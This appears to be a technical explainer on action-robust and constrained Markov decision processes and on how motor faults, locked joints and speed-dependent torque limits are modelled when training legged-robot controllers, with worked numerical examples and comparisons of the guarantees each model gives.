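# Action-robust Markov decision processes and actuator faults in constrained control

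## Background: commanded actions, executed actions and cost limits

An action-robust Markov decision process is a mathematical model for controlling a machine that may not do what its controller commands. The mismatch can come from noise, an outside force, a weak or failed motor, or a torque limit.

Kyon, a four-legged robot at the Italian Institute of Technology, weighs 68 kg and has twelve motorised joints, three per leg. Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network in simulation to keep Kyon walking when a motor fails (*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*). The network outputs a target angle for each joint fifty times a second, and a simple feedback rule converts the difference between the target and measured angles into a torque command for the motor. They simulated a weak motor by multiplying that torque by a factor between 0 and 1, from a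 random moment until the end of the run. With a factor of 0.25, a knee motor commanded to produce 40 newton-metres delivers 10. With a factor of 0, the knee swings loose. Knee faults were generally the hardest to handle, and the robot often switched to a three-legged gait.

At the instant the knee weakens, nothing in the network's output changes. The commanded action, meaning what the controller asks for, is the same as before. The executed action, meaning what the robot's body actually receives, is smaller. For a weakened motor, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, write the relation joint by joint:

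executed action = h × commanded action

Here h is the residual effectiveness, from 0 for a dead motor to 1 for a healthy one. The robot's next state depends on the executed action, not the commanded one, so a log of commands does not accurately show what the motors did. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* that actuator noise and limited power also make executed actions differ from commanded ones. It also matters where in the control chain the action is defined. Kyon's network outputs angles while the fault acts on torque, so halving the torque is not the same as halving the network's output.

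### The decision problem and its cost limit

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities P, which give the chance of each next state from the current state and action. For a walking robot, the state might include joint angles, joint speeds and the tilt of the body, and the reward might measure how closely the robot keeps to a requested speed. The Markov assumption is that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A hidden fault violates this assumption because two robots in the same pose with the same command will move differently if one has a weak knee, and the only way to tell them apart is from their recent history.

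A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value function gives the total reward to expect from a starting state s:

v(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. Gravina and colleagues used 0.97. The weights then add up to the equivalent of about 33 steps at full weight, or two-thirds of a second at fifty steps a second. At that rate, a reward five seconds away counts for about 0.0005 of an immediate one. An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomness and is best from every starting state (proof in Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). Much of this no longer holds when the model itself is uncertain.

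A constrained MDP adds a cost for each step and a budget d₀. Write R(π) for the expected discounted reward of a policy and C(π) for its expected discounted cost. The problem is then to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d₀

The cost might be 1 for every step in which a motor runs above its rated temperature. Since C(π) is an average over runs, a policy can meet the budget even if a motor overheats in one run out of ten. C(π) is also discounted, so with γ at 0.97, overheating that starts after a minute of walking adds very little to it.

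The usual way to solve such a problem is to put a price on cost. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, do this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a number that is never negative. They minimise a cost where the formula above maximises a reward; with the signs turned round, their function is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d₀)

The computation adjusts the policy π to raise L and adjusts λ to lower it. While the cost exceeds the budget, lowering L means raising λ, which increases the penalty on cost. Once the cost drops below the budget, λ moves back towards 0. The computation aims for a saddle point, a pair (π, λ) at which changing π alone cannot raise L and changing λ alone cannot lower it.

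### Planning for the worst model

Both problems so far take the transition probabilities P as known. A robust MDP puts an uncertainty set U of candidate models in their place and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π, min over P in U, of R(π, P)

Russel and colleagues treat the budget in the same way, requiring the highest expected cost under any model in U to stay within d₀. A policy that meets this constraint is robustly feasible. The constraint is stricter than the ordinary one because a gait that stays within the budget on healthy motors may exceed it when a knee weakens and the other joints carry more load.

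Grand-Clément gives a small example in which memory helps. From a start state, one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, after which the system returns to the start. The set U holds two models, which differ only in which action is the good one. The best policy without memory chooses between the actions with equal probability every time. A policy with memory can choose at random once, then use the observed reward to take the good action from then on. At γ = 0.9, the guaranteed return is about 2.4 without memory and 4.3 with it. A weak motor is more like this example than like noise, because it stays weak from one step to the next and the early steps provide information about it.

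For an arbitrary set U, even finding the worst model for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that stays fast as the problem grows. Most of the theory therefore relies on rectangularity, the assumption that the worst case is chosen separately in each state, so that fixing the transitions out of one state does not restrict the transitions out of any other. Grand-Clément's quick check for this is that no unknown parameter may appear in the transitions out of two different states. According to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026), much of the research has concentrated on a stricter version, which also separates the choice by action.

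If U is rectangular, and also closed, bounded and convex, one can solve the robust problem state by state:

v(s) = max over action probabilities in s, min over the models allowed in s, of E[ r + γ v(next state) ]

Without rectangularity this equation still has a solution, but the solution is only a lower bound on what the best policy guarantees.

Physical machines fail the check because a robot has one mass, which affects the transitions out of every state. The h of a weak knee does too. A rectangular set that covers the plausible masses also contains models in which the robot is heavy while it climbs and light while it brakes. *Robust Markov Decision Process*, a 2018 paper on this difficulty, describes rectangular sets as quite conservative because they allow no relation between the probabilities in different states.

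The alternative is to build the set from data, and there the numbers are discouraging. Russel and colleagues draw a ball around the estimated probabilities for each state and action, with radius

ψ = √( (2/n) · ln(S·A·2^S / δ) )

where n counts the recorded transitions from that state and action, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the tolerated chance of error. They drew 100 samples per pair in their own test, an inventory problem. With 100 samples the radius passes 2 somewhere below 300 states. Two probability distributions can never lie further apart than 2 on this measure, so at that point the set excludes nothing at all. Twelve joints at ten positions each already make 10¹² states, before anyone counts speeds. This ball is one simple choice and their method accepts others, but the designer is in an awkward spot. A set drawn from physics is small and not rectangular;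 a set drawn from counts is rectangular and, for a robot, hopelessly large. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, objected that it was not clear how to obtain uncertainty sets in the first place, and three years later Xu and colleagues still listed the choice of their structure as an open problem.

### The same problem as a game

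In game theory, a max-min problem can be described as a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The agent picks actions to raise the return, and an adversary, usually hypothetical, makes choices to lower it. In a one-step example, each player picks left or right, and the agent scores 1 if the picks match and 0 if they differ.

The value of a game is the score that the agent can guarantee itself and that the adversary can prevent it from exceeding. In the matching game the value is ½, because either side can secure that average by tossing a coin, whatever the other does. When both sides toss coins, their strategies form an equilibrium, which means that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The saddle point of a constrained MDP is an equilibrium in the same sense, with the second player choosing λ.

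Strong duality means that max-min equals min-max, so the order in which the two sides commit makes no difference. It fails in the matching game if both sides must choose without randomizing, because whoever commits first loses, so the agent scores 0 if it goes first and 1 if it goes second. If both sides choose by tossing a fair coin, the agent's expected score is ½ in either order.

Grand-Clément proves that strong duality holds for robust MDPs with closed, bounded, convex and rectangular uncertainty sets. The optimal robust policy is then also optimal for a worst-case model in the set. However, that model may have several optimal policies, so solving it as an ordinary MDP could produce one that performs poorly under other models in the set. The robust policy may have to randomise.

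### One number in place of a set

Under action robustness, the adversary can no longer change the transition probabilities, only the executed action. Tessler and colleagues defined two versions, in which a parameter α between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's strength. In a probabilistic action-robust MDP (PR-MDP), the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α. In a noisy action-robust MDP (NR-MDP), the executed action is always a weighted average of the two, with weight α on the adversary's action. At α = 0, both reduce to the ordinary MDP.

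This formulation is practical because α and the normal dynamics together define the uncertainty set, so the designer does not have to specify a radius for each state and action or list candidate models. The normal dynamics must still come from a simulator or the machine itself. Tessler and colleagues show that the PR-MDP's uncertainty set is convex and rectangular, so its definition guarantees the structure that makes robust problems solvable.

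They also acknowledge that a method with so few settings cannot handle every kind of worst case. An adversary that acts through the motors cannot reproduce a change that no motor command could cause. It is also too powerful to represent a fault such as a weak knee, because it can drive a joint the wrong way and do so differently in every state, whereas a weak knee produces too little torque in every state. α therefore does not measure the share of torque that a motor has lost.

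Anyone who builds or evaluates such a controller faces four questions. The first is which perturbation to plan for, an occasional takeover or constant interference, and whether either resembles the machine's actual faults. The second is how strong to make the perturbation. The policy may be unprepared if α is too small, but raising α too far can make it perform worse. When their PR-MDP policy did worse than an ordinary one at balancing a pole, Tessler and colleagues suspected that the adversary had been too strong for the task. The third question is whether to limit expected cost, which allows an occasional bad run, or to impose a limit at every step, which does not. The fourth is whether the limit must hold under perturbation or only in normal operation.

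Tessler and colleagues reason that extra weight acts on a robot like a force pushing against it, so they tested their policies on robots with changed mass. Friction and link length affect the dynamics differently, so claiming that the result extends to either requires a separate argument and test.

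## Choosing a perturbation model: occasional override or constant interference

Suppose a motor accepts commands from −1 (full reverse) to 1 (full forward). The agent commands 1, and an adversary of strength α = 0.1 chooses −1. In a PR-MDP, the motor executes 1 on about 90% of steps and −1 on the rest. In an NR-MDP, it executes 0.8 on every step. The average is 0.8 in both cases, but a robot that occasionally reverses behaves differently from one that is always slightly slow, and the best policy for one can work poorly for the other.

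### Mixing probabilities or mixing actions

Tessler and colleagues build both models on an ordinary MDP. Write π for the agent's policy and π̄ for the adversary's. A PR-MDP mixes the probabilities that the two policies give to each action a in state s:

π_mix(a | s) = (1 − α) π(a | s) + α π̄(a | s)

In effect, a biased coin decides at each step whose action the machine executes. An NR-MDP mixes the actions themselves. The agent draws a from π, the adversary draws b from π̄, and the machine executes

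(1 − α) a + α b

The objective is the same in both models, with rewards that depend on the executed actions:

max over π, min over π̄ of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The adversary minimises the total reward over the whole run, so it may pass up some immediate harm to steer the robot somewhere worse.

Blending two actions only makes sense if every weighted average of two allowed actions is also allowed. This is true of torques but not of a valve that is either open or shut. A PR-MDP works in both cases. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses it for problems with a finite list of actions. Besides robots, the paper mentions medical advice, where the patient may refuse the drug, forget it or take too much.

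Tessler and colleagues associate the PR-MDP with abrupt interruptions, such as a sudden push, and the NR-MDP with a constant interfering force. In a PR-MDP, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α, independently at each step. At 50 steps a second, α = 0.1 gives about five overrides a second, most of them lasting a fiftieth of a second. A push lasting a fifth of a second would need ten overrides in a row, and the chance that any given ten steps are all overrides is one in ten billion. At 500 steps a second, the same α gives about fifty overrides a second, each a tenth as long, so α has no physical meaning unless the designer also states the control rate. The interference in an NR-MDP is constant in the sense that it never stops, but the adversary can either hold the force steady or change its direction from one state to the next.

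The same α can also be mild in one model and severe in the other. Suppose α = 0.1 and the reward is −x², where x is the executed action, so the agent's best command is 0 in both models. In the PR-MDP, the adversary executes 1 or −1 on a tenth of the steps, and the expected reward is −0.1 per step. In the NR-MDP, the adversary can move x only 0.1 away from 0, which gives a reward of −0.01 per step. The two models agree when the reward and transition probabilities change linearly with the action, because then only the average action matters. Otherwise, an α tuned for one model gives no guidance on the other.

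### A PR-MDP as a robust MDP

An override changes where a command leads, so one can describe it as a change in the dynamics. If the agent commands a in state s, the probability that the next state is s′ becomes

P_α(s′ | s, a) = (1 − α) P(s′ | s, a) + α P(s′ | s, π̄)

The last term is the probability of reaching s′ when the adversary alone picks the action. The reward changes in the same way. Each adversary policy yields one model, and these models form the uncertainty set of a robust MDP. The set is convex because a mixture of two adversary policies is another adversary policy. It is rectangular because the adversary can follow a separate rule in every state. Tessler and colleagues show that planning against the adversary is therefore the same problem as planning for the worst model in the set.

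The formula also implies that the set is small. For any one state and command, the absolute differences between the probabilities in any of these models and the normal ones sum to at most 2α, which is 0.2 for α = 0.1. By the same measure, the data-driven ball of Russel and colleagues could grow until it excluded nothing. The PR-MDP's set is also narrow because it adds only outcomes that some command could produce from the current state.

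Liu and colleagues treat α as an upper limit on the probability that the adversary takes over. The definition allows this reading because the adversary can copy the agent's policy, in which case an override changes nothing. A guarantee at α = 0.1 therefore also covers every smaller override probability.

### Why a fixed action is enough in a PR-MDP

Write Q(s, a) for the total future reward when the machine executes a in state s and the game then continues with best play on both sides. The value of a state satisfies

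V(s) = (1 − α) max over a of Q(s, a) + α min over b of Q(s, b)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V(next state) ]

Tessler and colleagues derive this split for discounted rewards, and Liu and colleagues prove the equivalent result for tasks of fixed length. The agent's action appears only in the first term and the adversary's only in the second, because the coin decides which of the two is carried out at each step. The agent can therefore ignore b and take the action with the highest Q. Choosing at random would give an average of Q values, which cannot exceed the highest, so a PR-MDP always has an optimal policy with one fixed action per state. Strong duality also holds without randomising, unlike in the matching game.

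At each step, the agent therefore chooses the action it would choose if it were certain to keep control on that step. Its caution comes from Q, which accounts for future overrides. Suppose a robot can reach its goal along a ledge, for a reward of 10, or by a safe detour, for a reward of 8. On the ledge, any override makes it fall and earn nothing. With α = 0.1 and no discounting, the expected reward for crossing a two-step ledge is 10 × 0.9² = 8.1, so the robot crosses it. For a three-step ledge, the expected reward is 7.29, so the robot takes the detour.

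An NR-MDP makes the agent cautious within a single step as well. Suppose the reward is 1 if the executed action lies within 0.05 of 0.5, 0.8 if it lies within 0.3 of −0.5, and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.1, the PR agent aims for the narrow target because its expected reward is 0.9 there and 0.72 at the wide one. The NR adversary can shift the executed action by up to 0.1 in either direction, so it can make any fixed command miss the narrow target every time. The NR agent therefore commands about −0.55 and receives 0.8 whatever the adversary does. Of the two models, only the NR-MDP reveals when a task rewards more precision than the actuators can deliver.

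### When an NR-MDP calls for a random policy

An NR-MDP combines the two actions into one executed action, so the value no longer splits into separate terms. Let the reward be |x|, where x is the executed action, with commands between −1 and 1 and α = 0.1. This roughly models a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, where turning hard left and turning hard right are equally good and going straight is bad.

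In the PR-MDP, the agent commands 1 and the adversary executes 0 when it gets control, so the value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

In the NR-MDP, if the agent always commands 1, the adversary always plays −1, and the machine executes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Commanding −1 is no better, because the adversary then plays 1. A weaker command only makes the executed action weaker, so 0.8 is the best the agent can guarantee with a fixed action.

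Now let the agent toss a fair coin between 1 and −1. For any b that the adversary chooses, the expected reward is

½ |0.9 + 0.1b| + ½ |−0.9 + 0.1b| = ½ (0.9 + 0.1b) + ½ (0.9 − 0.1b) = 0.9

A push that lowers the payoff after heads raises it by the same amount after tails. The agent cannot average more than 0.9, because an adversary that plays 0 limits the payoff of every command to 0.9. The value of the game is therefore 0.9, and no fixed action guarantees it.

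Tessler and colleagues prove the general point with the reward x² in place of |x|. At α = 0.1, their formulas give 0.64 for the best fixed action and 0.81 for the coin toss. With the reward |x|, the coin toss guarantees 1 − α and a fixed action guarantees 1 − 2α for α up to 0.5, so the gap grows with α over that range. When the adversary has half the weight, it can hold a fixed action to 0, but the coin toss still gets 0.5.

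Many control tasks have no such gap. If total future reward is a concave function of the executed action, as −x² is, the agent gains nothing by randomising, because commanding the average of its random actions does at least as well against every b. Keeping a joint near its target angle is roughly a task of this kind. In these tasks the adversary has to be unpredictable, because if it always plays 1 when the reward is −x², the agent can command −0.11 and cancel the push almost exactly.

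In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) describe a robot walking east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the wind in each state always comes from the same side, the robot learns to push against it and keeps pushing after the wind has gone, which may make it unstable. To address this, they trained the policy against several adversaries.

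In their experiments, Tessler and colleagues trained networks with deterministic policies for both models, and acknowledged that this restriction can exclude the best policy for the NR-MDP. The likely loss depends on the task, and may be close to zero for balancing but substantial when the robot has to pass an obstacle on one side or the other.

### The order of moves

The coin toss gave the agent an extra 0.1 because the adversary did not know how the coin had landed. The formal NR-MDP makes the same assumption, since the adversary's action b depends only on the state. The adversary may know the agent's action probabilities, but not the action the agent has just drawn.

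If the adversary sees that action, it plays −1 after a 1 and 1 after a −1, so the machine executes 0.8 or −0.8. The reward is 0.8 every time, the same as for a fixed action, so randomising no longer helps. A designer who reports the value of an NR-MDP should therefore say whether the adversary sees the sampled action.

The two orders of play correspond to the two kinds of rectangular set. Grand-Clément shows that a robust MDP whose worst case separates by state and by action is a game in which the agent acts first and the adversary responds. If the worst case separates by state only, both sides choose simultaneously. In the standard NR-MDP, the adversary's choice of b applies to every command the agent might draw in that state, so the set separates by state only. An adversary that sees the command can choose a different b for each one, so the set then separates by action too. *Robust Deterministic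 Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) notes that randomising does not improve the worst case for sets that separate by both state and action. In a PR-MDP the order makes no difference, because the override replaces the command completely and the adversary would pick the same override after seeing the command.

The right order of moves depends on the physics. A gust of wind is independent of the controller's random number generator, so simultaneous moves describe it reasonably well. But if a worn gearbox takes 0.2 off the torque in whichever direction the motor turns, it leaves 0.8 after heads and 0.8 after tails. A policy credited with 0.9 for its coin toss would get 0.8 on such a machine. Extra mass also resists acceleration in either direction, and a weak motor loses torque both ways. The effect of all three faults depends on the executed command, and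 an adversary that moves second represents that dependence.

When it is unclear whether the adversary sees the command, it is safer to assume that it does. Extra information can only help the adversary, so a guarantee that holds when it sees the command also holds when it doesn't. In the example, this assumption lowers the guaranteed reward by 0.1 and simplifies the policy.

The choice of model depends on memory as well as timing. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) classifies robust models by what information the controller and adversary can each use, which may differ between them. One combination pairs a controller that remembers the past with an adversary whose rule never changes. This fits a permanently damaged motor better than either action-robust model does.

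### Adding a bounded error

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, leave the agent's action at full weight and add an error to it. In their action-adversarial MDP the machine executes

a + δ, with every component of δ between −ε and ε

Each motor takes commands from −1 to 1, and the bound ε applies to each motor separately, so the adversary can shift all of them by the full ε at once. Nie and colleagues used values of ε from 0.15, for a simulated four-legged "ant" with eight motors, to 0.3, for a lunar lander. They hold ε constant through each run, which they list as a limitation. In a small maze where forces moved a ball to a goal, the ordinary policy kept close to the walls, while the policy they trained for bounded errors stayed well away from them.

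For an engineer, ε is probably the easiest of these parameters to measure, since it is the largest difference between commanded and executed action, in the units of the command. If actions lie in [−1, 1], the NR-MDP blend (1 − α)a + αb adds an adversary's term between −α and α to an agent's term between −(1 − α) and 1 − α. An NR-MDP is thus an additive model with ε = α in which the agent has also lost a fraction α of its own range. Papers do not always distinguish the two models. For example, Vinitsky and colleagues call their model an NR-MDP, but they add α times the adversary's action to the agent's full action.

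Nie and colleagues leave the order of moves ambiguous. Their definition of robust value fixes δ before the agent draws its action. But in their PPO version, which uses random policies, the policy update computes the worst δ for an action already drawn, which makes the adversary the informed one. Their convergence proof also swaps a maximum over actions with a minimum over errors without justifying the swap. With the reward |x| and ε = 0.1, the two orders give 0.9 and 1 for fixed actions. Their TD3 version uses fixed actions, so there is no draw for the adversary to see.

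### Clipping

An additive error can push the executed action past the motor's limit. With ε = 0.25 and a command of 1, the sum can reach 1.25. Simulations usually clip actions, replacing any value outside the allowed range with the nearest value inside it. The result depends on whether they clip before or after adding the error.

Vinitsky and colleagues warn against clipping the sum, because the agent could then cancel the adversary by keeping its action at the limit. At a command of 1, clipping removes every outward push, but an inward push can still reduce the action to 0.75. To cancel that as well, the agent has to issue a raw command of at least 1.25, which keeps the sum at or above 1 whatever the adversary does. A policy that samples its commands from a normal distribution can do this, because the samples have no upper limit. Training would then reward oversized commands, and the adversary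 would have no effect on any joint that the agent drives at full power.

Vinitsky and colleagues therefore clip the two actions separately, the agent's to between −1 and 1 and the adversary's to between −0.25 and 0.25, and do not clip the sum. The simulated motor can then deliver 125 per cent of its rated maximum. This is reasonable if the disturbance is an outside force, which the motor's limit does not affect. It is wrong for noise on the command signal, because that noise is added before the limit applies, so the sum does saturate and an oversized command would mask the noise. The blend of an NR-MDP never leaves the allowed range, so it needs no clipping.

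The table compares the variants on the example with reward |x|, at α = 0.1 or ε = 0.1.

| Variant | Best guarantee with a fixed action | Best guarantee with a random action |
|---|---|---|
| PR-MDP | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| NR-MDP, adversary does not see the command | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| NR-MDP, adversary sees the command | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Additive error, separate clipping | 0.9 | 1 |
| Additive error, clipped sum, raw command between −1 and 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
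| Additive error, clipped sum, unlimited raw command | 1 | 1 |

In the three additive rows, the adversary does not see the command. The nominal strength is 0.1 in every row, yet the guarantees range from 0.8 to 1, so a published robustness figure means little without the perturbation model, the order of moves and the clipping rule.

### Which model for which disturbance

If the actions are discrete, only the PR-MDP applies. For continuous actions, the choice depends mainly on whether the disturbance is intermittent or constant, and on whether its effect depends on the action.

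| Disturbance | Model | Meaning of α | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine occasionally executes a wrong command | PR-MDP | Probability of an override at each control step | One fixed action per state, whatever the order of moves |
| Interference at every step, unrelated to the command just drawn, such as gusts of wind | NR-MDP with simultaneous moves | Weight of the adversary's action in the blend | May have to be random |
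| Interference at every step that depends on the command, such as gearbox drag | NR-MDP in which the adversary sees the command | Weight of the adversary's action in the blend | One fixed action per state |
| An error in the command with a known maximum size | Action-adversarial MDP | ε takes its place: the largest error in each component | One fixed action per state if the adversary sees the command; otherwise it may have to be random |

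## Representing actuator faults and torque limits

An adversary may do many things to a command, but a fault does one. Fitting α to a real machine therefore starts with the fault, written as a map from the commanded action to the executed one. Let the command a be a torque, as a fraction of the joint's rated maximum, so that it runs from −1 to 1. Stolte (2021), in *Actuator Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control*, a survey of 172 publications on road vehicles, gives a general form:

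executed action = h·a + c

Here h is the residual effectiveness and c is an additive fault, a torque the motor applies regardless of the command. With c = 0 and h between 0 and 1, the motor has lost part of its strength. With both at 0, the motor is dead, and the joint swings freely under gravity and contact forces, slowed only by friction. With h = 1 and a constant nonzero c, the motor has a bias, so at c = 0.1 it still produces a tenth of its rated torque when the commanded torque is zero. With h = 0 and a constant nonzero c, the motor's output is stuck at c.

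*Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation* (2025), a paper on heavy wheeled robots, uses the form (1 − w)a + wc, with w between 0 and 1. This is the same blend as in an NR-MDP, with the adversary's action c held constant.

Stolte also describes faults by the range of torque that remains, and the two descriptions are easy to confuse. "A 40 per cent loss" can mean that the motor delivers 0.6 times every command, or that it delivers the commanded torque up to 0.6 of full torque and saturates beyond that. Both motors deliver 0.6 at full command, but at a command of 0.5 the first delivers 0.3 and the second 0.5. For drive and brake faults, Stolte counts 66 publications on zero torque and 54 on a reduced range, but only 15 on a constant unwanted torque.

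The formula does not cover delays, because a delayed actuator executes a command from an earlier step. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025) simulate delay in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* by storing actions in a buffer and executing them late. At their control rate of 125 steps a second, each step of delay is 8 milliseconds. With a delay, the process is Markov only if the state includes the commands still waiting in the buffer.

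Delay can matter even when every motor works. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*, Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for Bolt, a two-legged robot with point feet, while varying many properties of the simulator, including a delay of up to two simulation steps. Only the variations in delay and joint friction proved indispensable for getting the policy to work on the real robot.

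### What h multiplies

When a policy outputs target angles, as Kyon's does, a fault can act before or after the feedback rule that turns them into torques.

Gravina and colleagues scale the torque, so a dead joint goes limp. Zhang and colleagues do the same on robots with torque commands, but on robots with target angles they scale the policy's output, which is an offset from a default pose:

target angle = default angle + s·h·a

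where s is a fixed scale. At h = 0 the target is the default angle, and the feedback rule still holds the joint there with a healthy motor. Suppose the joint is 0.1 rad away from its default angle and the feedback gain is 300 N·m per radian, the value on Kyon. The motor pulls back with 30 N·m. A dead motor would deliver none.

Zhang and colleagues used the version with target angles for Go2, a four-legged robot, and Cassie, a two-legged one. In that version, a joint at h = 0 no longer responds to the policy but can still carry weight, so their results at h = 0 provide little evidence about power loss.

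### Locked joints

A broken gear or jammed transmission can lock a joint at one angle. No choice of h and c describes this fault, because the lock fixes the joint's angle rather than its torque. The jammed parts exert whatever torque keeps the joint still. This torque, called a constraint force in mechanics, depends on all other loads on the joint at that instant, including those from the other motors.

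A leg made of two identical uniform rods, each of mass m and length l, hangs straight down at rest from a fixed hip, where a motor applies a torque T. If the knee swings freely, the thigh starts to move with an angular acceleration of 12T/(7ml²). If the knee is locked, the motor has to turn both rods as one body, and the acceleration is 3T/(8ml²), about 4.6 times smaller. The lock transmits a torque of 5T/16 to the lower rod. Halving the hip torque therefore halves the torque in the lock, even though the knee itself has not changed.

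A knee motor that applied exactly 5T/16 would produce the same motion at that instant, so the lock acts along the motor's axis. But the lock's torque has no rated maximum, so a landing that puts 80 N·m on the knee would overpower a 30 N·m motor but not the lock. The lock also reacts instantly, while a policy updates its command perhaps fifty times a second. The equations of motion change too, because the joint's angle and speed can no longer vary. A simulator should therefore model a lock as a constraint on the joint rather than a change to its torque.

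In *FT-WBC*, Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a Go2 carrying a robotic arm, and the only faults in training were weakened motors. To test the controller on locked joints, they approximated a lock by keeping one joint's commanded angle within 0.05 rad of a fixed value. The motor then holds the joint like a stiff spring, but its torque is limited, so the fault is milder than a seized gearbox. In simulation, the robot stayed up in 84.1 per cent of trials with the front-left calf locked in this way, but in only 67.2 per cent with the same joint dead. A calf that keeps its angle can still bear weight. Whether the policy would do as well with a true mechanical lock remains open.

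### The torque limit as a physical ceiling

Healthy motors also fail to deliver what a controller commands once the command exceeds what they can produce. That ceiling depends on speed. A turning motor generates a voltage of its own, the back-EMF, which opposes the supply. The faster it turns, the less voltage remains to drive current through the windings, and torque is roughly proportional to current. In the simplest model the available torque falls along a straight line:

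maximum torque = T₀(1 − ω/ω₀)

where ω is the speed, T₀ the torque at standstill and ω₀ the speed at which no torque remains. A joint with 30 N·m at standstill and none at 30 rad/s has 30 × (1 − 20/30) = 10 N·m left at 20 rad/s. A command for the full 30 N·m at that speed yields a third of it, as if h were ⅓, on a motor with nothing wrong.

Robot description files for simulators usually give each joint one maximum torque and one maximum speed, so the allowed combinations form a rectangle. For this joint, the rectangle permits 30 N·m at 20 rad/s, or 600 watts of mechanical power, but the real motor peaks at 225 watts, at half its top speed. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025), which studies a one-legged robot that does flips, warns that a policy trained with rectangular limits exploits combinations of torque and speed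 that the hardware cannot reach.

During braking, the back-EMF adds to the supply voltage. On the same line, voltage alone would allow 50 N·m against the motion at 20 rad/s, so the limit there comes from the motor's peak torque. Shin, Song and colleagues (2023) built this asymmetric region of allowed torques into the simulator for Hound, a 45 kg four-legged robot (*Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*). They also trained a policy without the region and tested it with the region switched on. The region made no difference below 3 m/s, because the motors never came near its boundary, but it lowered the reward from 4 m/s upward. With the region included in training, Hound reached 6.5 m/s on a treadmill, at the time the fastest run by a legged robot with electric motors.

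Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) have since more than doubled that speed. In *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, they report 13.2 m/s on a treadmill and 11.65 m/s outdoors for a 36.5 kg robot. Their motor model adds a second voltage, which grows with both speed and torque and uses up part of the supply, so the ceiling falls further at high speed. They compared three versions in simulation:

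| Torque ceiling during training | Top speed in simulation |
|---|---|
| Rectangle | 11.0 m/s |
| Simple motor model, without the extra voltage | 11.7 m/s |
| Refined model | 12.4 m/s |

The policy trained with the tightest torque limit produced the fastest robot. A policy trained with more torque than the motors can deliver learns strides that depend on it, so when the real limit applies, the robot loses power and starts to pitch. All three top speeds come from simulation, and only the refined version has a matching outdoor run.

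*Booster Lab* (2026) uses a cruder, more cautious method for a humanoid. It measures each motor's torque–speed curve and limits torque and speed to a rectangle whose corner is at the knee of the curve, where torque starts to drop. For the waist joint, the corner is at 25 N·m and 12.57 rad/s. This keeps the policy from training with torque the motor can't produce, but also from using speeds beyond the knee.

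A fault can change the torque limit. If the supply voltage in the example drops by a fifth, T₀ falls to 24 N·m and ω₀ to 24 rad/s. The joint then loses 20 per cent of its available torque at standstill but 60 per cent at 20 rad/s, where the limit falls from 10 N·m to 4 N·m. Because the loss depends on speed, a single value of h cannot describe this fault.

The order in which the loss and the torque ceiling act also matters. Suppose the command is 20 N·m at 20 rad/s, with a healthy battery and h = 0.5. If the loss occurs in the gearbox, after the motor, the ceiling cuts the torque to 10 N·m and the gearbox then halves it to 5 N·m. If the drive electronics halve the command before it reaches the motor, the motor delivers the full 10 N·m.

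### The torque limit as a cost

Protecting hardware requires a different kind of limit from a motor's maximum torque. A motor that can briefly produce 30 N·m may overheat if it produces more than 12 N·m for long. The torques in between are still physically available to the policy, so the designer has to discourage their use, typically with a cost in a constrained MDP.

Physical and chosen limits often appear together. In the region that Shin and colleagues use, the sloping edge is physical, but the flat top is a recommended maximum that protects the windings from burning out. *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits simulated torque to 10 N·m for walking but lets the same motors use their full torque for jumping, so the walking limit is a choice. Clipping torque to a chosen limit in simulation is safe if the robot's motor controller enforces the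 same limit. Otherwise, the policy may command torques above the limit, which the simulator always clipped but the real motor will carry out.

*Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) points out that a simulator can directly enforce a maximum torque but not a maximum force between foot and ground, because that force results from the whole motion.

Researchers have turned torque into a cost in two main ways. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) counts violations. Each joint whose torque leaves its desired range adds 1 divided by the number of joints to the cost, so an average cost of 0.01 means that 1% of joint readings are out of range. A joint just over the limit adds as much as one at double the limit. Roux and colleagues instead compute the excess, torque minus limit, and require the probability of a positive excess to stay below a chosen bound. Their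 policy for the robot Bolt must also satisfy limits on joint speed, joint acceleration and foot force.

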